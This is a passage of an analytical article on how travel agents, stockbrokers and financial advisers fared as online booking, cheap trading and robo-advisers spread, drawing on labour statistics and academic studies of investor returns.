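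The payroll count barely recovered, rising by 3,070 between May 2020 and May 2023. Washington state's count rose by 3,960, from 980 to 4,940, so the count in the rest of the country fell slightly. Nearly all of Washington's agents work in the Seattle area, where the online agency Expedia has its headquarters. A large employer there may have caused the increase by moving staff in or beginning to report them as travel agents. The 2025 figure in the table is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' total of 61,500 jobs minus the 12% who were self-employed. The bureau calculates that total differently from the payroll survey, so the apparent drop since 2023 may not be real.

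The count of everyone in travel agencies has a different weakness, because it includes online firms and all their staff. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, internet-only firms were already gaining market share in the late 1990s and needed less labour, partly because they had no local offices to staff. About 44,000 agents worked in the whole travel arrangement industry in 2025, so they made up at most about half of the 93,800 people in travel agencies. Some of the job growth before the pandemic may have gone to programmers and call-centre staff.

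### Independent agents and host agencies

Many agents now work for themselves through a host agency, a company that lets independent agents use its accreditation and its contracts with cruise lines and hotels. The supplier pays the commission to the host, which typically keeps a share or charges a regular fee. If a $20,000 trip pays $2,000 in commission and the host keeps 20%, the agent gets $1,600. Agents do not need an office or their own accreditation, so the work is cheap to start and easy to combine with another job.

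Official statistics include few travel agents who work as contractors. They show about 7,400 self-employed agents in 2025, while ASTA estimated a decade earlier that there were 40,000 or more contractors. ASTA's Erika Richter told Skift in 2016 that it was "hard to say" the profession had declined when the data left contractors out.

Richter's objection is right about the payroll survey. But Skift was discussing a count of 74,100 agents in 2014, the starting point for a ten-year projection, and those counts include the self-employed people found by the household survey. The household survey probably misses many contractors, because a teacher who sells four cruises a year would most likely be counted as a teacher.

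The number of travel agents fell even if contractors are counted generously. If all 40,000 contractors were still working in 2025, none of them were among the 54,000 employees, and there were no contractors in 2000, the total would have fallen from 124,030 to about 94,000, or 24%. The real fall was probably larger, because some agents were already independent in 2000. It would be larger still if measured in hours, because some contractors work only part time.

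### The claimed revival

People were already reporting a comeback by travel agents in 2016, when Skift cited a survey of 2,948 American leisure travellers by the marketing firm MMGY Global. In the survey, 19% had used a traditional agent for a vacation in the past year, up from 12% in 2013. The reports had some basis, since jobs in travel agencies rose 12% between 2014 and 2019.

Recent claims are much bigger. The Hustle, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the number of travel agents on LinkedIn rose 63% between 2024 and 2025. It also cited a survey by IBS Software, which sells software to the travel industry, in which a record 47% of Americans were using travel agents to book holidays.

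Neither figure fits the official counts. A 63% rise on a base of 60,000 agents would have added nearly 38,000 people in a year, but travel agency jobs fell by 4,100 that year, and the number of women working full time as agents fell by 1,000. LinkedIn counts people who describe themselves as travel agents, and anyone who signs up with a host agency can add the title to their profile, even if they sell no trips.

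Many of the newcomers do seem to arrive that way. Fora, a platform for independent agents that launched in 2021, says that 97% of its agents are new to the work. The Hustle reports that 35 of them sold more than $1 million of travel in their first year. At a 10% commission, $1 million in sales earns $100,000 before the platform takes its share. But The Hustle does not give Fora's total number of agents, so we can't tell what share of them those 35 represent. Most of the increase on LinkedIn is probably people trying the work part time, many of whom will earn little from it.

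The 47% figure is also hard to believe if it means human agents. It is two and a half times the share in MMGY's 2016 survey, while official counts of agents were 17% lower in 2025 than in 2014, so each agent would need roughly three times as many clients as a decade ago. Some people may have answered yes because they book through online travel agencies. The two surveys also asked different groups of people, and the true share may well have risen less.

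Full-time work may have revived a little. The number of women employed full time as agents rose from 40,000 in 2023 to 49,000 in 2024 and stayed near that level in 2025, slightly above the pre-pandemic number. The occupation is small, and this growth is far below 63%.

### Pay compared with other workers

In May 2025 the median travel agent on a payroll earned $50,160, or 98% of the $50,980 median for all employees. In 2000 the share was about 96%. The median agent earned $25,150 that year, according to the *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*. The median for all employees was roughly $26,100, an estimate based on the combined pay bands for 22 groups of occupations in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2000* (2001). That estimate assumes workers are spread evenly within the pay band that contains the median, so the 96% could be off by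 a point or two.

Two other measures give different levels of pay. One is the median weekly pay of full-time employed agents, from FRED's *Employed full time* series, which has a matching series for all full-time employees. The other is average pay from the employer survey, compared in the last row of the table.

| Measure | 2000 | 2011 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time agents, median weekly pay | $495 | $699 | $1,106 |
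| All full-time employees, median weekly pay | $576 | $756 | $1,204 |
| Agents' pay as a share of all, household survey median | 86% | 92% | 92% |
| Agents' pay as a share of all, employer survey median | 96% | – | 98% |
| Agents' pay as a share of all, employer survey average | 81% | 78% | – |

The 78% is travel agents' average pay of $35,740, from *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*, divided by the $45,790 average for all employees a year later, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2013). The one-year mismatch makes the percentage slightly too low. Agents are further behind on averages than on medians because a small number of very high earners raise the average for all employees, and few travel agents earn that much.

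Agents appear to have gained noticeable ground only in the household survey, and that result depends on the starting year. The ratio was 86% in 2000, but 90% in 2001 and 96% in 2002. It was down to 77% in 2017 and 81% in 2019, even though agencies were competing for qualified staff in 2019, according to Travel Market Report's *low unemployment impacts travel advisor hiring*. It then jumped to 94% in 2024. The employer survey shows no such jump. Its median pay for agents rose 18% between May 2020 and May 2025, while the household survey's median for all full-time employees rose 22%.

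Even if the household survey's gain between 2000 and 2011 was real, the selection effect could account for all of it. Agents' pay would then have risen about 8% more than other people's while 46% of the jobs disappeared. If the lowest-paid 46% of agents in 2000 had left and nobody else had, the median for the rest would have been about $31,200, which is 24% higher, without a raise for anyone. The median would have risen by the full 8% if about 55% of the lower-paid half and 36% of the better-paid half had left. If low-paid agents left at an even higher rate, those who stayed lost ground against other workers.

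Changes in the spread of pay give only weak clues about who left. Between 2000 and May 2020, pay near the top (the level that one agent in ten exceeded) rose 87%, compared with 68% at the median, which is consistent with a growing group of well-paid specialists. Over the next five years, pay near the top rose only 4%, while pay near the bottom rose 37%. Low-paid agents may have lost their jobs in the pandemic and not come back, or employers may have had to pay beginners more. Some of the best-paid employees may also have left to work independently.

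The published data are not enough to determine which of these happened, because they do not track individual agents. They also leave out the self-employed, who probably include both the most successful luxury specialists and the newcomers who sell a trip or two a year. The annual figures for employees are hourly pay multiplied by 2,080 hours, so they overstate what part-time agents earn. Part-time work is common among agents, and a half-time agent at the median rate earns about $25,000 a year.

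### Where the departed agents went

Very little is known about where agents went after leaving the occupation. Alderson writes that around 60,000 left between 2000 and 2020 and that most did not move upmarket, but offers no evidence for the second claim. The payroll count fell by 68,850 over those years, and many more people must have left, because agencies kept hiring some replacements.

Much of the decline could have happened without layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 5,900 openings a year for travel agents over the next decade with almost no job growth, which means nearly 10% of agents leave each year by retiring or changing occupation. Between 2000 and 2011 the payroll count shrank by about 5% a year. If agents were leaving at today's rate during those years, agencies could have shrunk that fast by filling a little under half of their vacancies. But that rate may have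 been different then, and agency closures still put people out of work, especially in 2001 and 2002.

Travel agents' other options might include the occupations the bureau lists as having similar duties. Among these, information clerks earned a median of $45,430 in 2025, secretaries and administrative assistants $48,310, and tour and travel guides $38,120, all less than travel agents. Event planners earned $61,160, but they typically need a bachelor's degree, while travel agents typically need only a high school diploma.

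## Stockbrokers: from paid trades to managing wealth

Airlines took seven years to stop paying travel agents a base commission. Stockbrokers' commissions came from their own customers and took 44 years to disappear. A small investor might have paid a few hundred dollars to buy shares before 1975, but since October 2019 the largest American online brokers have charged nothing for the same trade. Even so, the official count of securities sales agents, which includes stockbrokers, is far higher than it was in 2000, mostly because it also includes a growing number of bank staff. The big brokerage firms kept their business by charging clients a yearly percentage of their savings, which made a client with $1 million worth far more to them than one with $50,000.

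### What a commission paid for

From 1792 to 1975, members of the New York Stock Exchange charged commissions from a schedule of minimum rates, according to an article from New York University's Stern School of Business. By the end of that period, the exchange needed the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to approve its rates. Buying 100 shares of General Electric cost the same at Merrill Lynch as at its rival E.F. Hutton, according to InvestmentNews' *There's more evolution than revolution in zero commissions* (2019).

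Firms could not compete on price, so they competed by offering extra services. One commission often covered handling the order, the broker's advice and the firm's research reports, and customers who only wanted their orders handled could not pay less. On large orders, the broker's profit could reach 90% of the commission. Some big investors therefore took their trades to regional exchanges or to dealers outside the exchange.

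A retail broker, who served individual investors, first had to find clients. *Online Trading* (Wu, Siegel and Manion, 1999) describes the rest of the job. The broker followed the market, picked shares to suggest, phoned clients, and placed orders for those who agreed. The price could move while the broker was still making calls. Clients had trouble telling a well-informed recommendation from a sales pitch after a short conversation, but they had few other ways to get research or current prices.

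Brokers earned money only when clients traded. A client who bought sensible shares and kept them for 20 years therefore brought in little income, however good the advice had been.

### Price competition after May 1975

In 1968 the New York Stock Exchange asked the SEC for what it thought would be a routine rate increase. The Justice Department questioned whether commissions should be fixed at all. After an investigation, the SEC abolished fixed commissions on May 1, 1975.

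Large investors gained first. On orders of more than 10,000 shares, the average commission fell from 0.57% of the order's value in April 1975 to 0.31% in December 1978. Individuals had less bargaining power, and their commissions fell 6% in the year after the change, compared with 30% for institutions (Kelleher, 2019, *A Farewell to Fees*).

Individuals who wanted much lower commissions had to use a new kind of firm, the discount broker. Charles Schwab, the best known, paid its staff salaries instead of commissions. Discount brokers did no research, gave little advice, had few branches and took orders by phone. They also spent heavily on computers to cut the cost of processing each trade. Traditional firms, now called "full-service" brokers, cut their commissions by about 20% and added products such as insurance, municipal bonds and tax shelters. Many also gave quiet discounts to their best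 customers.

Discount brokers mostly attracted customers who traded often and chose their own shares, while customers who wanted help stayed with their existing brokers. Wu and colleagues single out independent research firms as the group that deregulation displaced. Brokers had paid these firms out of the old high commissions to please institutional clients. Once commissions fell, brokers had less money to pass on, and many research firms merged with brokers or started trading themselves.

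### From $70 to nothing

Online trading grew out of discount brokerage. Schwab offered trading software for home computers in 1984 and trading by phone keypad in 1989. E*Trade started in 1992 by processing orders for other brokers, then began selling directly to the public. Americans had about 300,000 online trading accounts in 1995, 9.3 million in 1999 and roughly 18 million at the end of 2000.

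The table shows how the price of a trade changed. Most figures come from Kelleher and NYU Stern, and the 2006 prices come from a Bloomberg report by Keoun (2006).

| When | Broker | Price of a trade |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 1975 | Any exchange member | A few hundred dollars |
| After May 1975 | Schwab | $70 |
| Early 1996 | Average of the ten largest online brokers | $52.89 |
| 1999 | Average of the ten largest online brokers | $15.75 |
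| 2006 | TD Ameritrade, online | About $10 |
| 2006 | Merrill Lynch, by phone | At least $120 |
| 2019, before October | Typical online broker | About $4.95 |
| October 2019 | Schwab, TD Ameritrade and E*Trade | $0 |

The first figure in the table is the least certain. Wu and colleagues put the discount brokers' price at $40 to $60, less than half the old rate, which suggests an old price of not much more than $100. The difference is probably due to order size, since larger orders carried higher commissions. The table's prices are also not adjusted for inflation, and Schwab's $70 was worth about $330 in 2019 money.

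Online brokers could keep cutting commissions because a trade cost them very little. In 2006 E*Trade spent $1.83 on processing for an average commission of $12.25. Brokers also earned interest on customers' idle cash and on loans to customers who bought shares with borrowed money, and dealers paid them for sending orders their way. In 1998 Ameritrade charged $8 a trade and E*Trade $14.95, but Ameritrade earned more per account ($536 against $451) because its interest income was much higher. E*Trade's chief operating officer told Keoun that by 2006 a customer with $10,000 in cash was worth as much to the firm as one who traded ten times a month.

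The start-up Robinhood launched a commission-free trading app in 2015 and made money from customers' uninvested cash. Schwab followed on October 1, 2019, and TD Ameritrade and E*Trade matched it within a day. Commissions had supplied almost half of Schwab's revenue in 2000 but only about 5% by 2019. TD Ameritrade relied on them more and expected its revenue to fall by about 15%.

Trades still went through an intermediary after all this, but it was now a company's software, and the customer did the choosing.

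### Merrill Lynch and online trading

Merrill Lynch, the most prominent full-service broker, resisted online trading at first. In 1998 John Steffens, who ran its business for individual clients, told a computer trade show in New York that do-it-yourself internet trading was "a serious threat to Americans' financial lives". He objected mainly to people investing without an adviser, and said in the same speech that Merrill would let its own clients place trades online. The firm also had a commercial reason to hold back. According to Wu and colleagues, full-service firms feared that a cheap online service would take business from their own brokers.

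In June 1999 Merrill announced an online account for people who wanted to trade on their own, at $29.95 a trade, almost twice the average at the big online brokers. In IR Impact's *Whither the broker*, Merrill spokesperson Susan Thompson called the account a "client migration path" and expected the full-service account to remain the firm's most compelling product.

Merrill introduced another account in the same year, called Unlimited Advantage, which mattered much more. Clients paid a yearly fee, set as a percentage of their assets, and got advice, research and most trades without a commission. By the end of 2000 it had more than 474,000 accounts holding about $83 billion, according to Merrill Lynch's *Form 10-K* for that year. That is an average of $175,000 each. The online account held $3 billion, or 0.2% of the money in Merrill's private client accounts, according to Merrill Lynch's *Excerpt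 of 2000 Annual Report to Stockholders*. Few of Merrill's clients wanted to trade alone, at least through Merrill, but low prices elsewhere still made it hard to keep charging the rest $100 or more for a trade.

In April 2000 Merrill also set up an online trading joint venture with the bank HSBC for investors outside the United States who made their own decisions. The venture never made a profit, and Merrill left it in 2002.

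### Charging by the trade and by the year

Suppose two clients, one with $50,000 and the other with $1 million, each make ten trades a year. The table shows what each would pay at the 2006 prices above and under a yearly fee of 1% of assets. Fees varied, so the 1% is only an example. For comparison, Merrill's private client business as a whole took in about 0.8% of its clients' assets in 2000 from commissions, fees and interest combined.

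| Way of charging | Client with $50,000 | Client with $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ten trades by phone at $120 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Ten trades online at $10 | $100 | $100 |
| 1% of assets | $500 | $10,000 |

When a trade cost $120, the smaller client was worth having. In practice the richer client would have placed bigger orders and paid more for each, but nowhere near twenty times more. At $10 a trade, neither client's commissions cover much of a broker's time. A percentage fee makes up the lost income only if the client is rich. With ten trades a year, the fee brings in more than the $120 commissions did once a client has more than $120,000, which is close to the $100,000 line that Merrill drew in 2001. That match depends on the assumed number of trades, so it shouldn't be given much weight.

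Advisers' limited time makes the difference even larger. Merrill's private client business took in about $600,000 per adviser in 2000. With a 1% annual fee, an adviser could bring in that much for the firm from 60 clients with $1 million each or from 1,200 clients with $50,000 each. In a 2,000-hour working year, the adviser could spend about 33 hours on each of the 60 wealthier clients, but only an hour and 40 minutes on each of the 1,200 others.

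Yearly fees also gave firms a steadier income. Merrill Lynch's commissions from private clients fell 45% between 2000 and 2002, from $4.5 billion to $2.5 billion, according to its 2002 annual report. Its income from asset management and account fees fell only 10%, because clients who stopped trading still paid those fees. But the move to fees was gradual. Accounts that charged a percentage of assets held 8% of private clients' money in 1998 and 16% in 2002.

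Thompson defended Merrill's yearly fees in 1999 by pointing out that its consultants were paid whether or not the client traded. But such a fee is a bad deal for a client who rarely trades and doesn't need advice. At the prices in the table, someone with $1 million who made two trades a year would have paid $240 a year in commissions and would now pay a yearly fee of $10,000. Whether the fee is worth it depends on the quality of the advice, which is as hard for clients to judge as it was in 1975.

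### Merrill's cuts from 2000 to 2003

Between 2000 and 2003 Merrill shed 6,670 financial advisers, closed a quarter of its branches and sent clients with less than $100,000 to call centres, according to Keoun. The company's own reports support most of this. The 1997 and 2003 figures in the table come from Merrill filings on the investor website of Bank of America, which later bought the firm.

| End of year | Merrill's financial advisers |
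|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,900 |
| 1998 | 17,800 |
| 1999 | 18,600 |
| 2000 | 20,200 |
| 2001 | 16,400 |
| 2002 | 14,000 |
| 2003 | 13,500 |

The fall from 20,200 to 13,500 matches Keoun's figure after rounding. Merrill appears to have closed more than the quarter of its offices that Keoun reported, since it had over 1,000 in 2000 and about 670 in 2002, according to its own reports. Those totals are worldwide, though, and Keoun may have counted only American branches.

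The number of advisers is also worldwide, so its fall overstates how many American brokers lost their jobs. Merrill sold its Canadian private client business in 2001 and cut back heavily in Japan. Its total staff fell 45% outside the United States between 2000 and 2002, compared with 23% inside the country.

According to its company reports, Merrill sorted its American clients in 2001 by how much they had to invest. Clients with more than $10 million got specially accredited advisers. Those with less than $100,000 got a telephone service, the Financial Advisory Center, which Merrill presented as a more effective and cheaper way to serve them. People still did this work, but these clients no longer had a particular broker who knew them. Around that time, the Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook described call centres in which hundreds of agents took orders and gave advice by phone, often in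 shifts around the clock.

Assets in private client accounts fell 23% between 2000 and 2002, mostly because the stock market fell, but assets per remaining adviser rose from about $73 million to $82 million, and revenue per adviser rose about 5%. Part of the revenue increase is probably a selection effect, because a firm cutting almost a third of its advisers is likely to keep the ones who bring in the most.

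### The stock market or the internet?

Merrill's cuts came after online trading had spread and during the worst stock market since the 1970s, and the timing suggests that the market caused them. Online accounts grew from almost nothing to millions between 1995 and 2000, yet Merrill added 5,300 advisers over the last three of those years, some of them by buying a Canadian broker, Midland Walwyn. The number of advisers started to fall only when share prices did. By the end of 2002 the Nasdaq index of mostly technology companies was 74% below its peak.

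The online brokers also did badly. Schwab's customers made 242,000 trades a day in 2000 and 134,100 in 2002. E*Trade lost money in 2001 and 2002 and closed its trading centre on Madison Avenue. If Merrill's clients had simply been moving online, online trading should have risen. Full-service firms also held about 15% of American households' financial assets in both 2000 and 2006, while the discount brokers' share rose from 7% to 10%.

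The effect of technology is easier to see after the market recovered. Schwab, E*Trade and TD Ameritrade earned about $4 billion in trading commissions in 2000, and an analyst expected them to earn only $2.4 billion in 2006 because the price of a trade had fallen so far. Merrill had about 15,000 advisers by 2006, roughly as many as in 1997 and a quarter fewer than at the peak. It had not brought its small clients back from the call centre. The head of its private client business told Keoun that the firm focused mainly on clients with more than $250,000, and that plans for the rest had not got beyond "the stage of wonder and analysis".

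So the crash probably determined when the advisers left and caused most of the departures. Cheap trading helps explain why small clients in particular lost their brokers, and why the firm did not rush to win them back.

The effect of the 2008 crash is harder to assess. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Securities, Commodities, and Financial Services Sales Agents* gave 312,200 jobs for 2010, about 4% more than in 2002, so the occupation was no smaller after the second crash than after the first. The two figures are too far apart in time to show how many jobs were lost in 2008 and 2009, or how many of those were at firms that failed for reasons unrelated to retail clients.

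### Jobs and pay since 2000

The table combines two official counts. The count of employees comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and the 2002, November 2003, May 2004 and May 2023 editions of its *Occupational Employment and Wages*. The wider count adds the self-employed, and its latest figure comes from the current edition of the bureau's profile, *Securities, Commodities, and Financial Services Sales Agents*.

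| Year | Employees | Average pay | Employees and self-employed | Median pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 269,310 | $70,410 | – | – |
| 2002 | 254,600 | $85,710 | about 300,000 | – |
| 2003 | 239,990 | $85,760 | – | – |
| 2004 | 240,500 | $91,040 | – | – |
| 2010 | – | – | 312,200 | $70,190 |
| 2023 | 479,630 | $109,710 | – | $76,900 |
| 2024 | – | – | 514,500 | $78,140 |

The number of employees fell 11% between 2000 and 2003, while Merrill's adviser count fell 33%. The number of employees then doubled by 2023, which looks like a strong recovery for an occupation whose main product had become free.

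Most of the growth was in banks. The occupation includes people who sell checking accounts, loans and credit cards, as well as investment bankers and traders. In 2002 more than half of the 300,000 jobs, or at least 150,000, were in the securities industry. By 2024 the industry's share was 32%, or about 165,000 jobs, while banks and other lenders had 54%. The number of agents in securities firms may therefore have barely changed in two decades. It also held up after trades became free in October 2019. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 176,050 employees in May 2020 and 172,400 in May 2023. Its survey combines three years of answers, so the May 2020 figure mostly reflects employment before the change.

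Data USA's *Securities, commodities, & financial services sales agents*, which uses a Census Bureau survey of households, instead shows a 17% decline, from 252,429 people in 2014 to 209,310 in 2024. This count probably covers a narrower group than the employer survey, because people describe their own jobs and few bank branch employees who open accounts would say that they sell securities. Its average salary of $203,547, nearly double the employer survey's figure for 2023, also suggests a narrower and better-paid group.

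By the mid-1990s Merrill called its brokers "financial consultants", and from the early 2000s its reports called them "financial advisors". The government counts personal financial advisers separately from brokers, so an employee who stopped selling shares for commission and began managing savings for a yearly fee could move from one occupation to the other without changing employers. Part of any decline in the number of brokers therefore comes from brokers becoming financial advisers, and the published figures don't show how large that part is.

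Average pay rose 29% between 2000 and 2004, even though commissions were shrinking for much of that time. The departure of lower earners can explain only part of the increase. Employment fell by 28,810, and even if all of those missing workers had earned nothing in 2000, their absence would have raised the average by only 12%, to about $78,800. Ordinary wage growth would explain some of the rest. Newcomers may also have earned more than the people they replaced, or the occupation may have shifted towards investment banking.

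From 2010 to 2024 median pay rose only 11%, much less than prices. An unofficial site, WageDex's *Career Outlook*, puts the median at about $79,000 in May 2025. This time the selection effect probably held pay down, because so many of the new jobs were in banks. In 2024 the median agent earned $60,900 at a bank or other lender and $103,370 in the securities industry. Within the securities industry, average pay rose from $128,880 in 2020 to $149,860 in 2023.

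None of these figures covers retail brokers alone. Agents in New York State earned $197,490 on average in 2023, and much of that is surely the pay of investment bankers and traders. The bureau expects the remaining broker jobs to become more specialized. Because people can make simple share purchases online without a broker, it expects firms to hire agents with particular expertise and strong customer-service skills.

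### What happened to customers who traded alone

Customers who left their brokers saved a lot on each trade. In 1999 Shun Yan Cheung, a mathematics professor at Emory University, told IR Impact that a live broker would be of no use and that Cheung's own picks had beaten the Dow Jones index "hands down" the year before. But the SEC received 2,508 complaints in the first seven months of its 1999 financial year, ten times as many as in all of 1998, although the number of online investors was also growing very fast.

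The best evidence on returns comes from *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), in which the finance professors Brad Barber and Terrance Odean followed 66,465 households at a large discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, the average household earned 16.4%, and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. Over six years at those rates, $10,000 would have grown to about $26,900 in the market and $19,100 for the households that traded most. Before trading costs, households that traded frequently and those that rarely traded did about equally well, so the frequent traders fell behind mainly by paying for trades that gained them nothing.

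Costs were not the whole problem, since some investors did worse after moving to cheap online trading. In *Online Investors* (2002), Barber and Odean looked at 1,607 investors who switched from phone to online trading in the 1990s. Before the switch, they had beaten the market by more than 2% a year. Afterwards, they traded more often and more speculatively, and trailed it by more than 3% a year. Barber and Odean blame overconfidence, since people who have just done well tend to credit their own skill, and plenty of data and a fast connection can make them feel they know more.

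Some of that reversal must be luck running out, since people are more likely to want to trade by themselves after a good run, and lucky runs usually end. But that alone would have brought these investors back to about the market's return, and they ended up well below it. The investors who went online early were also not typical, so the size of the loss may not apply to the millions who followed.

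Neither study shows that these customers would have done better with a broker. The average household in the first study trailed the market by 1.5 percentage points a year, not much more than a 1% advisory fee would have taken. An adviser might have kept the busiest traders from hurting their returns so much, but one paid by commission would have had a reason to encourage their trading. The cheapest course was to buy a broad fund and leave it alone, which didn't require a broker. Free trades, which InvestmentNews compared to free drinks at a casino, made this cheaper still, but they also removed a small cost that might have made eager traders hesitate.

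## Financial advisers and automated portfolio advice

Robo-advisers put savers' money into broad funds and mostly leave it there, for about a quarter of the fee of a human adviser who charges 1% a year. The first independent ones opened to American savers around 2010. By 2020 the five largest robo-advisers managed $283 billion, according to *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024). Yet the number of human financial advisers grew by about half between 2010 and the mid-2020s, and their median pay rose faster than other workers'. The fund company Vanguard ran the biggest robo-adviser of the 2010s, which used software to choose the investments and human advisers to talk to clients.

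### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

Wealthfront, the company that Reher and Sokolinski studied, had no human advisers. A new client answers questions about age, income, savings and what they would do in imaginary investment situations. The software uses the answers to calculate a risk score, one of 20 steps between 0.5 and 10. Each score has a fixed mix of ten exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares and mostly track an index of shares or bonds. Older clients get a smaller proportion of shares, as do poorer clients, who have less to fall back on in a bad year.

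The mixes come from a method that the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. It selects the combination with the highest expected return at a given level of risk, using estimates of how much each fund earns and how closely the funds move together. If two funds each swing by about 20% a year and their swings are unrelated, a portfolio split equally between them swings by only about 14%. The method depends on good estimates, and past returns are a poor guide to future ones.

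The software then buys the funds and rebalances them, which means keeping the mix close to its target. Suppose a client puts $6,000 into shares and $4,000 into bonds, and shares rise 20%. The account is now worth $11,200, with 64% in shares. To get back to 60%, the software sells $480 of shares and buys bonds. Vanguard's version checks accounts every quarter and trades only if the mix has drifted far enough.

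Some services also sell investments that have lost money to cut the client's tax bill. If a fund bought for $10,000 is now worth $8,000, the software sells it and buys a similar fund, and the client can set the $2,000 loss against gains elsewhere. At a 15% tax rate, that saves $300 this year. Most of the saving is tax postponed, because the replacement fund cost only $8,000 and will show a bigger taxable profit when it is sold. The method doesn't help in retirement accounts, where gains aren't taxable each year.

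### What the software leaves out, and what it costs

Choosing investments is a small part of a financial adviser's job. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Personal Financial Advisors*, advisers also help with insurance, mortgages, estate planning, taxes and saving for education, and they adjust the plan when a client marries or has children. Wealthfront also offers some planning software, but clients have to know what to ask it. A client who owes $10,000 on a credit card at 20% interest should almost certainly pay that off before investing, but a questionnaire about income and savings may never reveal the debt. The software also doesn't phone clients when the market drops.

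The table shows what different services cost on a $100,000 account that grows 4% a year before fees. Wealthfront's fee is from the time of the study. The fee for Vanguard's combined service comes from *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024), and the fee for its cheaper Digital Advisor comes from *Despite the hype, future of advice is hybrid* (InvestmentNews).

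| Service | Yearly fee | Cost in the first year | Account after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adviser charging 1% | 1% | $1,000 | $180,600 |
| Vanguard, software and human adviser | 0.30% | $300 | $206,800 |
| Wealthfront, software only | 0.25% | $250 | $208,800 |
| Vanguard Digital Advisor | 0.20% | $200 | $210,800 |

Without any fee the account would reach $219,100, so the 1% adviser costs the client $38,500. About $28,000 of that is the fees themselves, and the rest is growth the client would have earned on them. No row includes the funds' own charges. Most of the saving comes from automating the investments, and adding a person costs surprisingly little more, at least on an account this size.

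### Small savers

An adviser who charges 1% a year earns $50 from a client with $5,000, which would not cover the cost of a single meeting. Software costs very little per extra client, so it should be able to serve such people. But until the summer of 2015, Wealthfront required at least $5,000 to open an account, at a time when the median American household had about $17,000 in savings and investments.

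On July 7, 2015, the robo-adviser Wealthfront cut its minimum deposit from $5,000 to $500. Reher and Sokolinski tracked deposits by 9,702 clients from seven months before the cut to almost eight months after it. They defined the middle class as people with savings between $1,000 and $42,000, the second and third fifths of American households. This group made up about 15% of the clients who joined before the cut and 31% of those who joined after. The number of richer people joining did not change, so a general rise in interest in robo-advisers is an unlikely explanation. Over half of the middle-class clients who joined before the cut had deposited exactly $5,000, which suggests that the minimum had been holding people back. Almost nobody in the poorest fifth joined, even at $500.

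The researchers estimate that the new clients gained the equivalent of 0.8% of lifetime spending, and that those over 55 gained about three times as much as those under 35. These estimates rely on a model of what people would have earned alone, so they are less certain than the change in who joined. The study also covers people who already wanted an automated service, many of whom already owned shares. Reuter (2022), in *Discussion of "Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management"*, warns about extending results from this selected group to everyone. Wealthfront charged nothing on accounts under $10,000, hoping small clients would become profitable as they grew richer. Most of the newcomers therefore got the service free, so the study provides little evidence of what they would have paid.

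Other firms followed. Merrill Lynch launched an automated service in 2017 with a $5,000 minimum and later lowered the minimum to $1,000, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill drops robo-advice minimum to $1,000*.

### Do clients end up with better investments?

Rossi and Utkus followed more than 55,000 Vanguard customers who had managed their own investments until they joined its combined service between 2015 and 2017. After they joined, the share of their money in index funds rose from 46% to 81%, the share in international funds rose from 11% to 31%, and the share in cash fell from 19% to 2%. Their return per unit of risk (return above that of a safe investment, divided by volatility) rose by 16%. This was entirely because risk fell, as expected returns also fell slightly. People who had held few shares, few foreign investments and few index funds gained the most.

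Clients also spent about six fewer hours a year on their investments, which the researchers value at $450. But a typical client paid nearly $700 a year more than before. Average fund charges fell from 0.23% to 0.10%, saving about $530 a year on the median portfolio of $407,652, while the 0.30% advisory fee added about $1,220. In return, clients got less risk, less work and some contact with an adviser. That may well be a good deal for them, but it would be a worse one for somebody who already held a cheap, diversified fund.

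These customers had chosen to sign up, so Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive, not causal. The customers were also rich and already invested with a company known for cheap index funds. People who start with worse investments might gain more from the same software, if they could be persuaded to use it.

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) comes closer to an experiment, though the tool it studies was unusual. In July 2015 an Indian brokerage firm gave its clients a program that loaded the shares they owned, calculated a better mix from three years of daily prices, and could add up to 15 heavily traded shares. The client could accept all the trades with one click. Clients who had owned one or two shares roughly doubled the number, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Clients who had owned more than ten shares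 traded more and paid more in fees, with no better returns. Everyone became less prone to some common mistakes. For instance, the tendency to sell winning shares sooner than losing ones fell by about 30%.

Some clients might have adopted the tool because they had just decided to take investing seriously, and they might have improved without it. To address this, the researchers used sales calls in which the firm's brokers promoted the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it with clients who missed a broker's call on the same day. Clients with few shares still ended up owning more of them, but the fall in risk disappeared. Even this comparison is not fully random, because everyone in the first group had agreed to try the tool, while the second group must include people who would have refused.

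The finding about extra trading probably doesn't apply to American robo-advisers, which buy funds instead of individual shares and trade without asking. It is less clear whether robo-advice works because the trading is automatic. Rossi and Utkus think automatic trading is crucial, citing a German experiment in which very few households followed good advice when they had to act on it themselves. But *Do robots make us better investors?*, a Toulouse School of Economics summary of research on a French service, reports that fully automatic rebalancing did only slightly better than sending people alerts and letting them decide. The two results may not conflict, because people with savings plans at work may find a rebalancing alert easier to follow than a recommendation to change all their investments.

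### What a human adviser adds

People who use human advisers mainly want peace of mind, an expert's opinion and someone to make decisions for them, according to a survey by Rossi and Utkus summarized in D'Acunto and Rossi's *Robo-Advising* (2020). Those who choose robo-advisers are more interested in better returns. In Vanguard's *The value of human and robo advice*, 88% of robo-adviser clients said they would be willing to switch to a human. But people who say this may not switch, and Vanguard sells both kinds of advice. In a J.D. Power survey of people who invest without an adviser, only 17% of those using robo-advisers said they were "definitely likely" to take on a human one, according to EMARKETER's *Robo-advisory may be the gateway to human-advised relationships*.

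Better evidence comes from what clients do. *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) studies a service in which software chose the portfolio and each client with a large enough account had a personal adviser. An earlier version, *Algorithm Aversion* (2023), identifies the service as Vanguard's. New clients got whichever adviser was free, so good advisers did not get easier clients. The researchers rated each client's adviser by how many of that adviser's other clients had stayed, then split the advisers into a better half and a worse half.

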